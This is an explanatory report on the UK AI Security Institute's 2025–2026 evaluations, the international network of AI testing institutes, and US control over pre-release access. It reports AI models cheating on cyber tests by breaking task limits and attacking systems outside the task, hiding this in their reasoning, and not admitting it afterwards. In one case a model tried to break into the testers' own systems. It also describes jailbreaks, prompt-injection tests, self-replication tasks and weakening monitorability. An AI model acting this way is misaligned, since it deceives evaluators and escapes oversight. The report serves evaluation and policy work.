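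The sceptics were right that Mythos Preview was not unique for long. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and its release did not cause a catastrophe. The Last Ones also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but many real networks are weakly defended.

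AISI designed Zero Energy to be much harder. Its fictional company keeps its corporate, management and research systems in separate Windows domains, signs or encrypts internal traffic, and runs automated protection on its computers. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 attempts. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved all 11 of the runs it completed, and that an unrelated technical fault cut short the twelfth.

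The newer model was also much cheaper. Help Net Security reported that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The newer model's fastest run cost about $50. The computing would cost an attacker very little, though they would still have to get into a network and past the model's safeguards.

The testers gave the models a goal but no advice on how to reach it. The models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of original research on its earlier ranges. It called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

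That fairly describes the models' skill, since more money or better tools might have helped them. But the network was also easier to break into than a well-run real one. The designers had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored login details, because the set worked badly in the simulation. The misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. AISI plans to test future models starting both outside and inside the network.

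Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into the networks of some British organisations unaided. He did not think the test proved that they could defeat any well-protected organisation or avoid a capable security team.

Some of this was already known. In Irregular's earlier tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 15%. Neither model solved any in the hardest category. OpenAI had also warned of a "potential shift in capabilities". AISI added the finding that the models could take over a whole network with no planted weakness, and did so almost every time. AISI said in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that it expected to test other developers'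 models in future, so the result is not a ranking of companies.

### Safeguards

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The jailbroken systems gave answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

More encouragingly, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes a roughly 40-fold rise in the effort needed to find a jailbreak between two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. In each case an expert tried to find a universal jailbreak that would make the system answer requests related to biological misuse. This took 10 minutes on the earlier system, because the expert could use a weakness that was already public. It took more than seven hours on the later one, and the expert had to invent a new attack.

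Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, but that figure describes only one pair of systems and one kind of request. Biological misuse is among the areas that developers defend best, and AISI usually found safeguards in other areas much easier to get past. Some of the rise also reflects how poorly the earlier system was protected. Fixing a publicly known weakness can make a tester's job much longer without making the safeguards especially strong.

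The result is still good news because AISI expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours, and a delay gives a developer more chances to notice an attack and ban the user. The institute credited extra layers of protection, such as better training in refusing requests and separate systems that monitor conversations as they happen.

Other recent systems remained vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, an AI security company, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into them. This is useful for governments to know because it means weak safeguards are largely a company's choice.

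In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems. If attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks, the cost of computing will matter more than expert time, so measuring safeguards in hours of expert work may soon make less sense.

### Biology and chemistry

AISI has private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry, on topics such as designing experiments and laboratory techniques. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024. By late 2025 the best model scored about 60% higher than they did, which works out to roughly 61%. Since the questions are private, developers could not have produced these scores themselves.

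Models are even better at working out why an experiment has gone wrong. A model first beat human experts at this in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model that AISI tested beat them, the best by almost 90%. In mid-2025 models also overtook experts at answering questions based on images, such as a photograph of bacteria in a dish. This could make expert help available to many more people, because a beginner may not know how to describe a problem in words.

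The most important question is whether the models help people without training. AISI asked non-experts to write instructions for viral recovery, a laboratory process for producing live virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Multiplying the odds of success by 4.7 raises the success rate by a smaller factor. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded (odds of one to four), the success rate for the group with AI would be about 54%, or 2.7 times as high. That would still be a large effect, and even the bottom of the confidence interval would mean a rate of about 41%.

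Writing good laboratory instructions is much easier than following them. AISI tested a selection of AI-written instructions in a laboratory and found that they could work. It also reported that novices with access to a model can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This link does not prove that using the model more helped, because the most determined novices may also have asked it the most questions.

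In 2025, models could find the genetic sequences needed to design a *plasmid*, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, even when nobody told them which sequences to look for. But they struggled to complete the design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. AI models graded many of the answers in these tests, and AISI acknowledged that it was still working out how to check these graders.

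In October 2026 AISI published results on a possible safeguard for open-weight models that work with proteins. Removing dangerous material from the training data reduced the models' harmful abilities and left useful ones mostly intact. However, the protection did not necessarily last if someone trained the model further, which is a serious weakness because anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model.

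### Copying, cheating and oversight

AISI tests some of the skills a model would need to escape human control. One set of tasks covers the steps a model would need to take to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

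These tasks are simplified, and models did worst at the last stages, copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world and found no evidence that any model had tried to copy itself without being asked.

The institute also looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in more than 2,700 records of its earlier tests. It found no reasoning about sandbagging, although a few models recognized that they were being tested and behaved differently. The search relied on what the models had written, so it would have missed any sandbagging they did not mention in their written reasoning.

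All five models that AISI checked for cheating in cyber tests had cheated, though nobody had told them to. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going outside its limits to reach the goal by a shortcut. An AI monitor searched the test records for attempts. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview.

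The gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the three OpenAI models are too close to rank with confidence. AISI found no clear link between ability and cheating, and suspected that how a company trains its models matters more. The true rates may be higher, because the monitor could have missed some attempts.

Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not part of the task, and probed the testing software for answers. When asked about it afterwards, they did not reliably admit to what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left the cheating out, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

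In one test, a setup error made the task impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI published this account on 21 July, four days before agents in another of its tests began acting against real people. AISI therefore already knew that an agent given a broken task might look for a way around it.

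Other researchers had documented models cheating on tests before AISI did. CAISI built a tool to search its own past tests for cheating, and cheating seriously affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI added a comparison between companies' models and better evidence that asking a model whether it cheated is a poor check. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a score. It believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its results, but it can't be certain, and testers may not have time to read transcripts this way before a release.

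These findings make it more important that people can see what a model is doing. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities to examine how oversight might get harder. The researchers expected the methods for checking models, monitoring them and investigating incidents to become less reliable unless somebody intervened.

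The institute then began to track the problem in its tests of unreleased models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than expected. This may be the most worrying of the British findings, because it affects the others. If monitors become less reliable, later studies could find less cheating only because models have become better at hiding it or no longer write down their reasoning.

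### Persuasion and emotional support

For its *Science* study of persuasion, AISI measured people's views on political issues before and after they talked to an AI model, and compared the results with a control group. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger. After such training, small models that anyone can download could rival much larger ones, so the leading companies are not the only ones that can offer persuasive AI.

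The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. One of the most effective was to tell a model to fill the conversation with facts that sounded checkable, but more of its claims were then wrong. Developers can test for this loss of accuracy, which is a more specific concern than the general fear that chatbots will manipulate voters.

AISI's research on how people use chatbots was more reassuring. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, said they had used one to look into election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In experiments, people who asked a chatbot about political issues learned about as much as those who searched the internet, and both groups believed less misinformation afterwards.

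The two sets of results are compatible, because answering a voter's questions is a different use of a chatbot from setting one up to change the voter's mind. AISI also acknowledged that other studies had less reassuring findings about misinformation.

The institute has also studied emotional dependence on AI. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in Britain, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year, and 4% did so every day. When a popular companion service stopped working, users of an online forum about it posted far more than usual, and many described anxiety or lost sleep. People who post during an outage are likely to be the most attached users, so their posts are weak evidence of how common such dependence is.

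### Chinese models and the American results

The joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 found that the Chinese model trailed the leading closed American models at cyber tasks.

The British institute's own tests give a better idea of the size of the gap. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, AISI gave two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short cyber tasks and the longer attack in The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse than GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones.

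In 2025 AISI had found open-weight models to be six to ten months behind. Its newer estimate of four to seven months may be slightly too high, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the Chinese models. Those models' safeguards hardly affected the tests, as DeepSeek V4-Pro only occasionally refused a task and the testers then asked again.

The Chinese models were also cheaper to run. An attempt at a range with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got stuck earlier, so its lower cost per attempt does not imply a lower cost per success. But on short tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 per task, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

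I think the way the American reports compare models is a bigger problem than the missing censorship findings that Khanna complained about. Comparing a Chinese open-weight model with closed American ones mixes up two differences, the country a model comes from and whether people can download it. A company that wants to run a model on its own computers needs to know how Kimi K3 compares with American models it could also download.

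The comparison with closed models is still useful for national security. But "four to seven months behind" is more useful than "behind the United States", because defenders then know how long they have to prepare. Haigh expects open-weight models with cyber skills comparable to the Astra models to arrive during 2027. Developers will not be able to withdraw these open-weight models or stop users from removing the safeguards.

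## What does the international network do?

The ten members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes compare their ways of testing AI, write guidance and occasionally run a test together. This work differs from the assessment of Kimi K3, which two members, Britain and the United States, carried out as a pair. As far as the reports on the Network's three published tests show, the models were already public, and the members cared more about the method than the scores. The Network's founding statement does not oblige members to do anything.

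### From one Seoul meeting to another

The idea for the Network dates from the AI Seoul Summit, the follow-up to the Bletchley summit. On 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union issued the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, in which they said they wanted to link their institutes. Germany and Italy signed it but never joined the Network, and Kenya joined without having signed.

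Members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission statement* (2024) lists four areas of planned work. For research, members would study the risks and abilities of advanced AI with outside scientists and share the most relevant results. For testing, they would build common practices, perhaps by running joint tests or sharing the results of national ones. For guidance, they would look for shared ways to interpret tests, so that one government could understand another's findings. For inclusion, they would give information and tools to countries at all levels of development. The statement qualifies each of the four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so any member can limit its participation.

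The institutes' directors met in Vancouver in July 2025. That December the members met in San Diego, alongside the NeurIPS research conference, and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The new name is clumsy, but it describes the work better than the old one, since the Network had mostly produced test methods.

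In February 2026 the members published a paper on their points of agreement on evaluation, and planned to meet again at the AI Impact Summit in India. In July they met in Seoul with companies and civil society groups and completed their first guide to good practice. The AI Security Institute then listed the same ten members as at the launch, and said they would next concentrate on testing AI agents.

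### The first two joint tests

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) give the best account of each member's role in all three tests. They found no later test published by October 2026.

| Test | Led by | Other members that ran models | Models | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | None named | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of three parts |
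| Languages and cyberattacks, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Australia | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language part | 10 |
| AI agents, July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Australia, France, South Korea, EU | Not named | 9, in the part on fraud and data leaks |

The institutes ran the pilot to find out how to run a test together. Experts from the three leading institutes met every week while they ran Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public *benchmarks*, or standard sets of questions. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* acknowledges that at least two of these were probably "saturated", meaning that good models all score so highly that the results no longer distinguish between them. This mattered little for the pilot's purpose. Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

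In the second test, members checked whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%, without identifying which was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest of all against jailbreaks. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

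The more useful finding was that automated grading made the models look safer than they were. An AI model graded all the answers, and then people who knew the languages well checked its grades. They disagreed with it on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. In a typical disagreement, the tested model had opened with a warning and then given the harmful information, and the AI grader had accepted the answer because of the warning.

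Human graders had trouble too. Canada's institute had the prompts translated into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the model to violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The correct answer depended on the country, so translating the prompt was not enough.

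### The test of AI agents

Nine of the ten members, all except the United States, took part in the third test, which had two parts. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest test the Network had run.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email or a bank account. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A third group of requests was innocent but vague or risky, such as a request to post a list of messages, one of which contained a password.

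The larger agent passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These rates reflect both safety and competence, because an agent failed a task if it did harm, but also if it refused an innocent request or couldn't work the tools. In English, the agents made mistakes carrying out about 30% of the innocent tasks. France's institute, which worked on the test, considered a single overall rate extremely hard to interpret and recommended a separate rate for each kind of task.

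Comparisons between languages are shaky as well. The larger agent passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. With 156 tasks in each language, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.571 × 0.429 / 156 + 0.474 × 0.526 / 156) ≈ 0.056,

which gives a margin of about 11 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. The gap of just under 10 points could be chance. (Matching each task with its translation might narrow the margin.) The institutes also ran each task only once.

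Graders noticed that agents that went along with a harmful request often completed it in English but only got partway in Farsi, because they were worse at using the tools. Canada's institute expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves. Hidden instructions succeeded less often in Farsi, and a government that saw only that result might have drawn the opposite conclusion.

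This time two AI models graded the agents. One disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one case, the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the AI graders classified the request as innocent.

Britain led the other part, on cyberattacks, which was really an experiment in how to test models. Three members ran two open models, called E and F in the report, on 40 harder hacking challenges and 79 easier ones. They then changed one part of the set-up at a time and measured how the score changed.

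| What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| The set of challenges | By far the largest effect: Model E solved about 68% of the easier set and 11% of the harder one |
| *Temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is | Model E's score on the easier set fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings; Model F's barely changed |
| The instructions | No significant effect, and slightly lower scores when the testers asked for step-by-step reasoning |
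| The tools | No significant effect overall, because the agents found ways round the missing tool, but they used far more tokens |
| The token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| The number of attempts per task | Less uncertainty up to five attempts, and little improvement after that |

Most of the changes mattered less than the testers had expected, which is reassuring only for these two models. Model E reached the token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder challenges, usually after repeating itself without making progress. A stronger model could benefit from more tokens, as the British institute's 2026 work on computing limits suggests.

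The report is inconsistent about which model was sensitive to temperature. Its closing advice names F, but its detailed figures all indicate E. Model F could also choose only from the 64 likeliest next tokens, while E had no such limit, so a high temperature allowed E's output to vary much more. Two institutes could therefore report the same temperature but have run quite different tests if their token limits differed.

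Mistakes in the test setup distorted the results at least as much as any deliberate change. The instructions for one challenge referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or services that did not respond, appeared in 40% of F's failed attempts and 13% of E's. Some of those attempts would have failed anyway, but the faults probably made the models look weaker than they were.

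Chance also affected the results. On the easier set, 45 of the 79 challenges were ones that Model F solved in some attempts and failed in others, and for Model E the number was 39. For around half the challenges, then, testers would have learned little from a single attempt about whether the model could solve them.

### What the members agree on

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network's February 2026 paper, lists eight points of agreement. Testers should decide what they want to learn before they begin, and choose on that basis whether to measure a model's best performance or its ordinary performance. They should publish enough for others to repeat the work, check for faults (for instance by reading transcripts), and report the uncertainty in their results. Reports should describe each evaluation separately and put the main findings in words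 a policymaker can follow. Tests should resemble real use and account for different languages and cultures.

Few scientists would object to these standards, but the Network's own reports do not fully meet them. The reports do not name the models that members used in the agent test, so outsiders cannot repeat it.

Members left five harder questions open. They had not agreed on whether every test needs a *risk model* (an explicit account of how the thing it measures could lead to harm), what to do first when money is short, how much to publish, how rigid a standard report form should be, or how to test a whole AI product rather than the model inside it. Three institutes have since offered answers. France's advises testers to ask which decision a result could change, and to start with a cheap test that shows whether a longer one is worthwhile. Singapore's has written about testing whole systems,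 and Canada's about what to publish.

The July guide from the Network (now called NAAIMES), *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. It sensibly advises that graders must always apply the same criteria when comparing models, but that prompts may differ if the aim is to see the best each model can do.

The members reasonably limited the guide to automated tests because new evaluators are likely to start with them. The guide does not cover agents, attacks on safeguards, uplift studies or tests of how a model tends to behave, nor does it explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. The British institute has made its most important findings in these areas, so the guide will help newcomers much more than it helps that institute.

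### Agreements between pairs of countries

The closest cooperation happens outside the Network. In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to develop common methods, exchange staff and run at least one joint test on a public model. Britain also has agreements with Canada and Australia. The Canadian one, from May 2024, provides for staff exchanges and joint research.

The British and American institutes soon moved from testing a public model to testing unreleased ones, first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then, as NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes, o1. No Network test is known to have involved an unreleased model. The difference is due more to the developers than to the wording of the agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to work with both institutes, so the institutes could discuss a confidential model without bringing in anyone new. A test by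 all ten members would require a developer to trust eight more governments with its unreleased model.

Even the US and UK institutes kept some of their work separate. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that they had run "separate but complementary tests" on Claude and published only the American results for biology. The partnership also doesn't guarantee access, as the British institute found with Mythos 5.1.

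### What members can share, and the question of China

Methods are the easiest thing for institutes to share. Singapore can publish its instructions for graders without making anyone more able to cause harm, and other institutes can then find mistakes in them. The same is true of testing software and of most results for models that anyone can download.

Test questions are harder to share, because developers can train on any that become public. Members could exchange questions privately, but each extra copy makes a leak more likely. Details of a working jailbreak, or of how a model helped with a biological weapon, are dangerous in themselves. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, the Canadian institute's approach is to be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, while withholding jailbreak details and sensitive datasets on weapons and cyberattacks.

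This rule works well for publishing, but it helps less with confidential exchanges between governments, where the information often belongs to a developer that shared it on certain terms. An institute that passed it on without permission might not get access to the developer's next model. Members could still send one another early warnings that omit the method of attack, for example that a type of safeguard has failed and that others should check for the same weakness. Such a warning would be more useful to a small institute than another guide.

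The problem is more serious with China, which is not a member. The case for including it is that Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, which people in every member country can download, so a fault in one of them matters to all members. Much of the Network's work could also be shared without harm, because it has relied heavily on public benchmarks and open models. Its tests have included Mandarin and Cantonese, with no Chinese institute to check the results.

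If China joined the network, members might speak less freely about weaknesses in American models or about tests for weapons, because a rival government would be listening. It is also unclear who would represent China, since its AI safety association has no clear authority to speak for the state. The American government would probably refuse to admit China anyway, as NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists "counter authoritarian influence" among the aims of American participation.

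Full Chinese membership therefore looks unlikely, and it may not be necessary. Chinese researchers could join a test of how agents behave in Mandarin without seeing anything secret. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, suggests linking the institutes to the United Nations' Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 researchers that all 193 member states set up. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wants a more global understanding of what to measure. The link would also give the institutes a channel to China without requiring its admission to the Network.

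### Does the Network save work or make results comparable?

The network saves its members some work, mainly in testing models across languages. Few institutes could have translated and checked thousands of prompts in ten languages on their own. In the joint test of AI agents, members also divided up the reading of transcripts. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry association, cites the network's multilingual testing as evidence that safeguards can weaken outside English, so the results have reached people who build models.

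There is no sign that members divide the testing of frontier models among themselves. In July 2026 the British and American institutes published separate tests of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Some repetition is useful because a second team may catch the first one's mistakes, but it would reveal more if the institutes planned it and used the same tasks and settings.

The Network has done less to make results comparable. After the second test, Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* recommended agreeing on grading criteria in advance and running tests on common software. Members used common software in the third test, which covered agents, but still reported different figures for the same result. Canada's section of the report gives the larger agent's English pass rate as 57.1%, while France's gives 60%, perhaps because the two treated unclear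 cases differently. Such differences within a shared test are a reason for caution when comparing scores from separate tests, such as a British score and a Korean one.

Members also have unequal control over what they measure. In every test, the institutes in charge ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent test, but Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in this way does not give a country the power to carry out its own evaluations. They want every participant to have direct access to models and to lead at least one part of a test. There is no record of Canada, a rich country, running a model in any of the tests either, so money can't be the whole reason. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. Still, the AI graders were least reliable in languages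 such as Kiswahili, and the people best able to notice their mistakes had little say over how the graders worked.

### What the United States still contributes

American institute staff helped run the pilot in 2024. In the second test, they only commented on the analysis of cyberattacks. They did not take part in the third, although the other members used software that CAISI had written for one of its sets of hacking challenges. The United States did attend the Vancouver meeting that July, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and CAISI hosted the one in San Diego.

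NIST said in February 2026 that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network and promote technical practices that reflect American values. It also noted that the points of consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work, including its draft guide to automated benchmarks.

The Network's July guide supports that claim. It builds on the same American draft and refers readers to it for details, including on agents, which the guide does not cover. The United States therefore has a good deal of influence over how the other nine members test AI, though there is no record of it helping to run a model for the Network since the pilot.

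## Who decides whether an institute sees a model?

No British or American law gives an AI safety institute the right to test a model before release, so developers decide what to share and when. In 2026 the American government began to take part in those decisions. In June it barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and in September it reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them.

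### What the agreements promise

Britain's early access began in May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited Sunak in Downing Street and promised to let government experts test their newest models, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, several of them before release.

Governments have described the later agreements only in outline. The British ones provide for access "before deployment", according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. That phrase doesn't specify how long testers get. In practice, outside testers have had between zero and more than 20 working days before release. A developer that hands over a model two days before launch has met this term, but the testers can do little more than run their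 question sets.

The depth of access varies too. At a minimum, testers send prompts to the version that the public will get. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI also gave the British institute versions that do not refuse harmful requests and let testers see the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger, according to the British law firm Burges Salmon. Developers are more reluctant to share information about training, which testers sometimes need to explain what they find. The British researchers needed it when they studied Mythos 5's attack on a real software project.

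The public outlines also do not specify who has the final say on publishing results, and the parties can change the terms in private. When the American centre announced its new agreements in May 2026, a spokesperson said that its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic now "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, normally records what two parties intend to do and cannot be enforced in court.

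### Why developers agree, and what they fear

Companies get free expert help, including some they could not buy, such as checks that draw on secret knowledge of weapons. The institute's specialists also find ways past safeguards before criminals do. In The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, Xander Davies, who leads one of the institute's red teams, said that companies "actually strengthen their system with us".

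A government's test can also make a company's statements more believable. The British institute published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. Cooperating with an institute may help a company sell AI to governments, too. In February 2025 the UK government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and in the same announcement the company promised to keep working with the institute.

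Developers may also cooperate in the hope of avoiding stricter laws. That month Peter Kyle said that Britain would make the voluntary agreements mandatory, as Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* noted. A company that expects such a law has a reason to show that it isn't needed. This motive is hard to prove, and it must have weakened as the months passed without a law.

Companies also have reasons to withhold access. Each new tester gives someone another opportunity to steal a model or learn how it works, and details of training and safeguards would help competitors as well as attackers. Testing can delay a launch, particularly if several governments want to do their own, and the results may embarrass the company. In 2026 American companies also began to worry that helping a foreign institute might anger their own government.

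### Disputes before the summer of 2026

In April 2024 the news website Politico reported that leading companies had not given the British institute the access they had promised in 2023, although the institute had by then tested at least one model before release. That autumn the British and American institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which showed that two of the leading companies were now willing to share unreleased models.

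In 2025, a group of British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, in part because the company had been slow to explain how outsiders had tested the model. Neither the institute nor Parliament could do much more than complain.

Access looked much more secure in April 2026, when the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. It also received Anthropic's next models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before their release. A minister told the House of Lords this on 16 June, in a debate that Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces. By then, the American government had already cut off foreigners' access to both models.

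### Washington starts to decide

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for "any foreign national", including the company's own foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* attributes the order to national security and a disagreement over a possible jailbreak. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the European Union had negotiated for weeks to get Mythos and lost it within days of being offered it.

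The government lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* announced that Fable 5 would return for users worldwide the next day, but that Mythos 5 had so far returned only to a set of American organisations, with the government's approval. Britain's AI Security Institute had access to Mythos 5 by late July, if it ever lost it. The institute disclosed that it used the model then in 43 of the 122 test runs that led to its security incident.

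In late June, while the order against Anthropic was still in force, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The office of the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of the two behind the request. Cairncross had just told the American centre to stop publishing its assessments.

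Officials insisted that all this was voluntary. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes one as saying that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". But CNBC's unnamed sources, whose account is summarised in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, said that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners that get their most powerful models early. The sources' version seems closer to the truth, because a company that has received a binding order with immediate effect will hesitate to refuse a request from the same government.

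### September and October 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. The company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to widen access, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

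By 9 September the Financial Times had reported that the British institute had not received Mythos 5.1 before launch, the first such exclusion for a major model. Unnamed British officials cited by the paper feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The Cabinet Office would not criticise Anthropic. Its spokesperson replied that only the previous week the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September.

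On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting (Byrne (2026), *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to him later that month, probably in reply, and confirmed that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He also wrote that the institute's "trusted relationships" still let it test models that marked jumps in ability across the industry, as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported.

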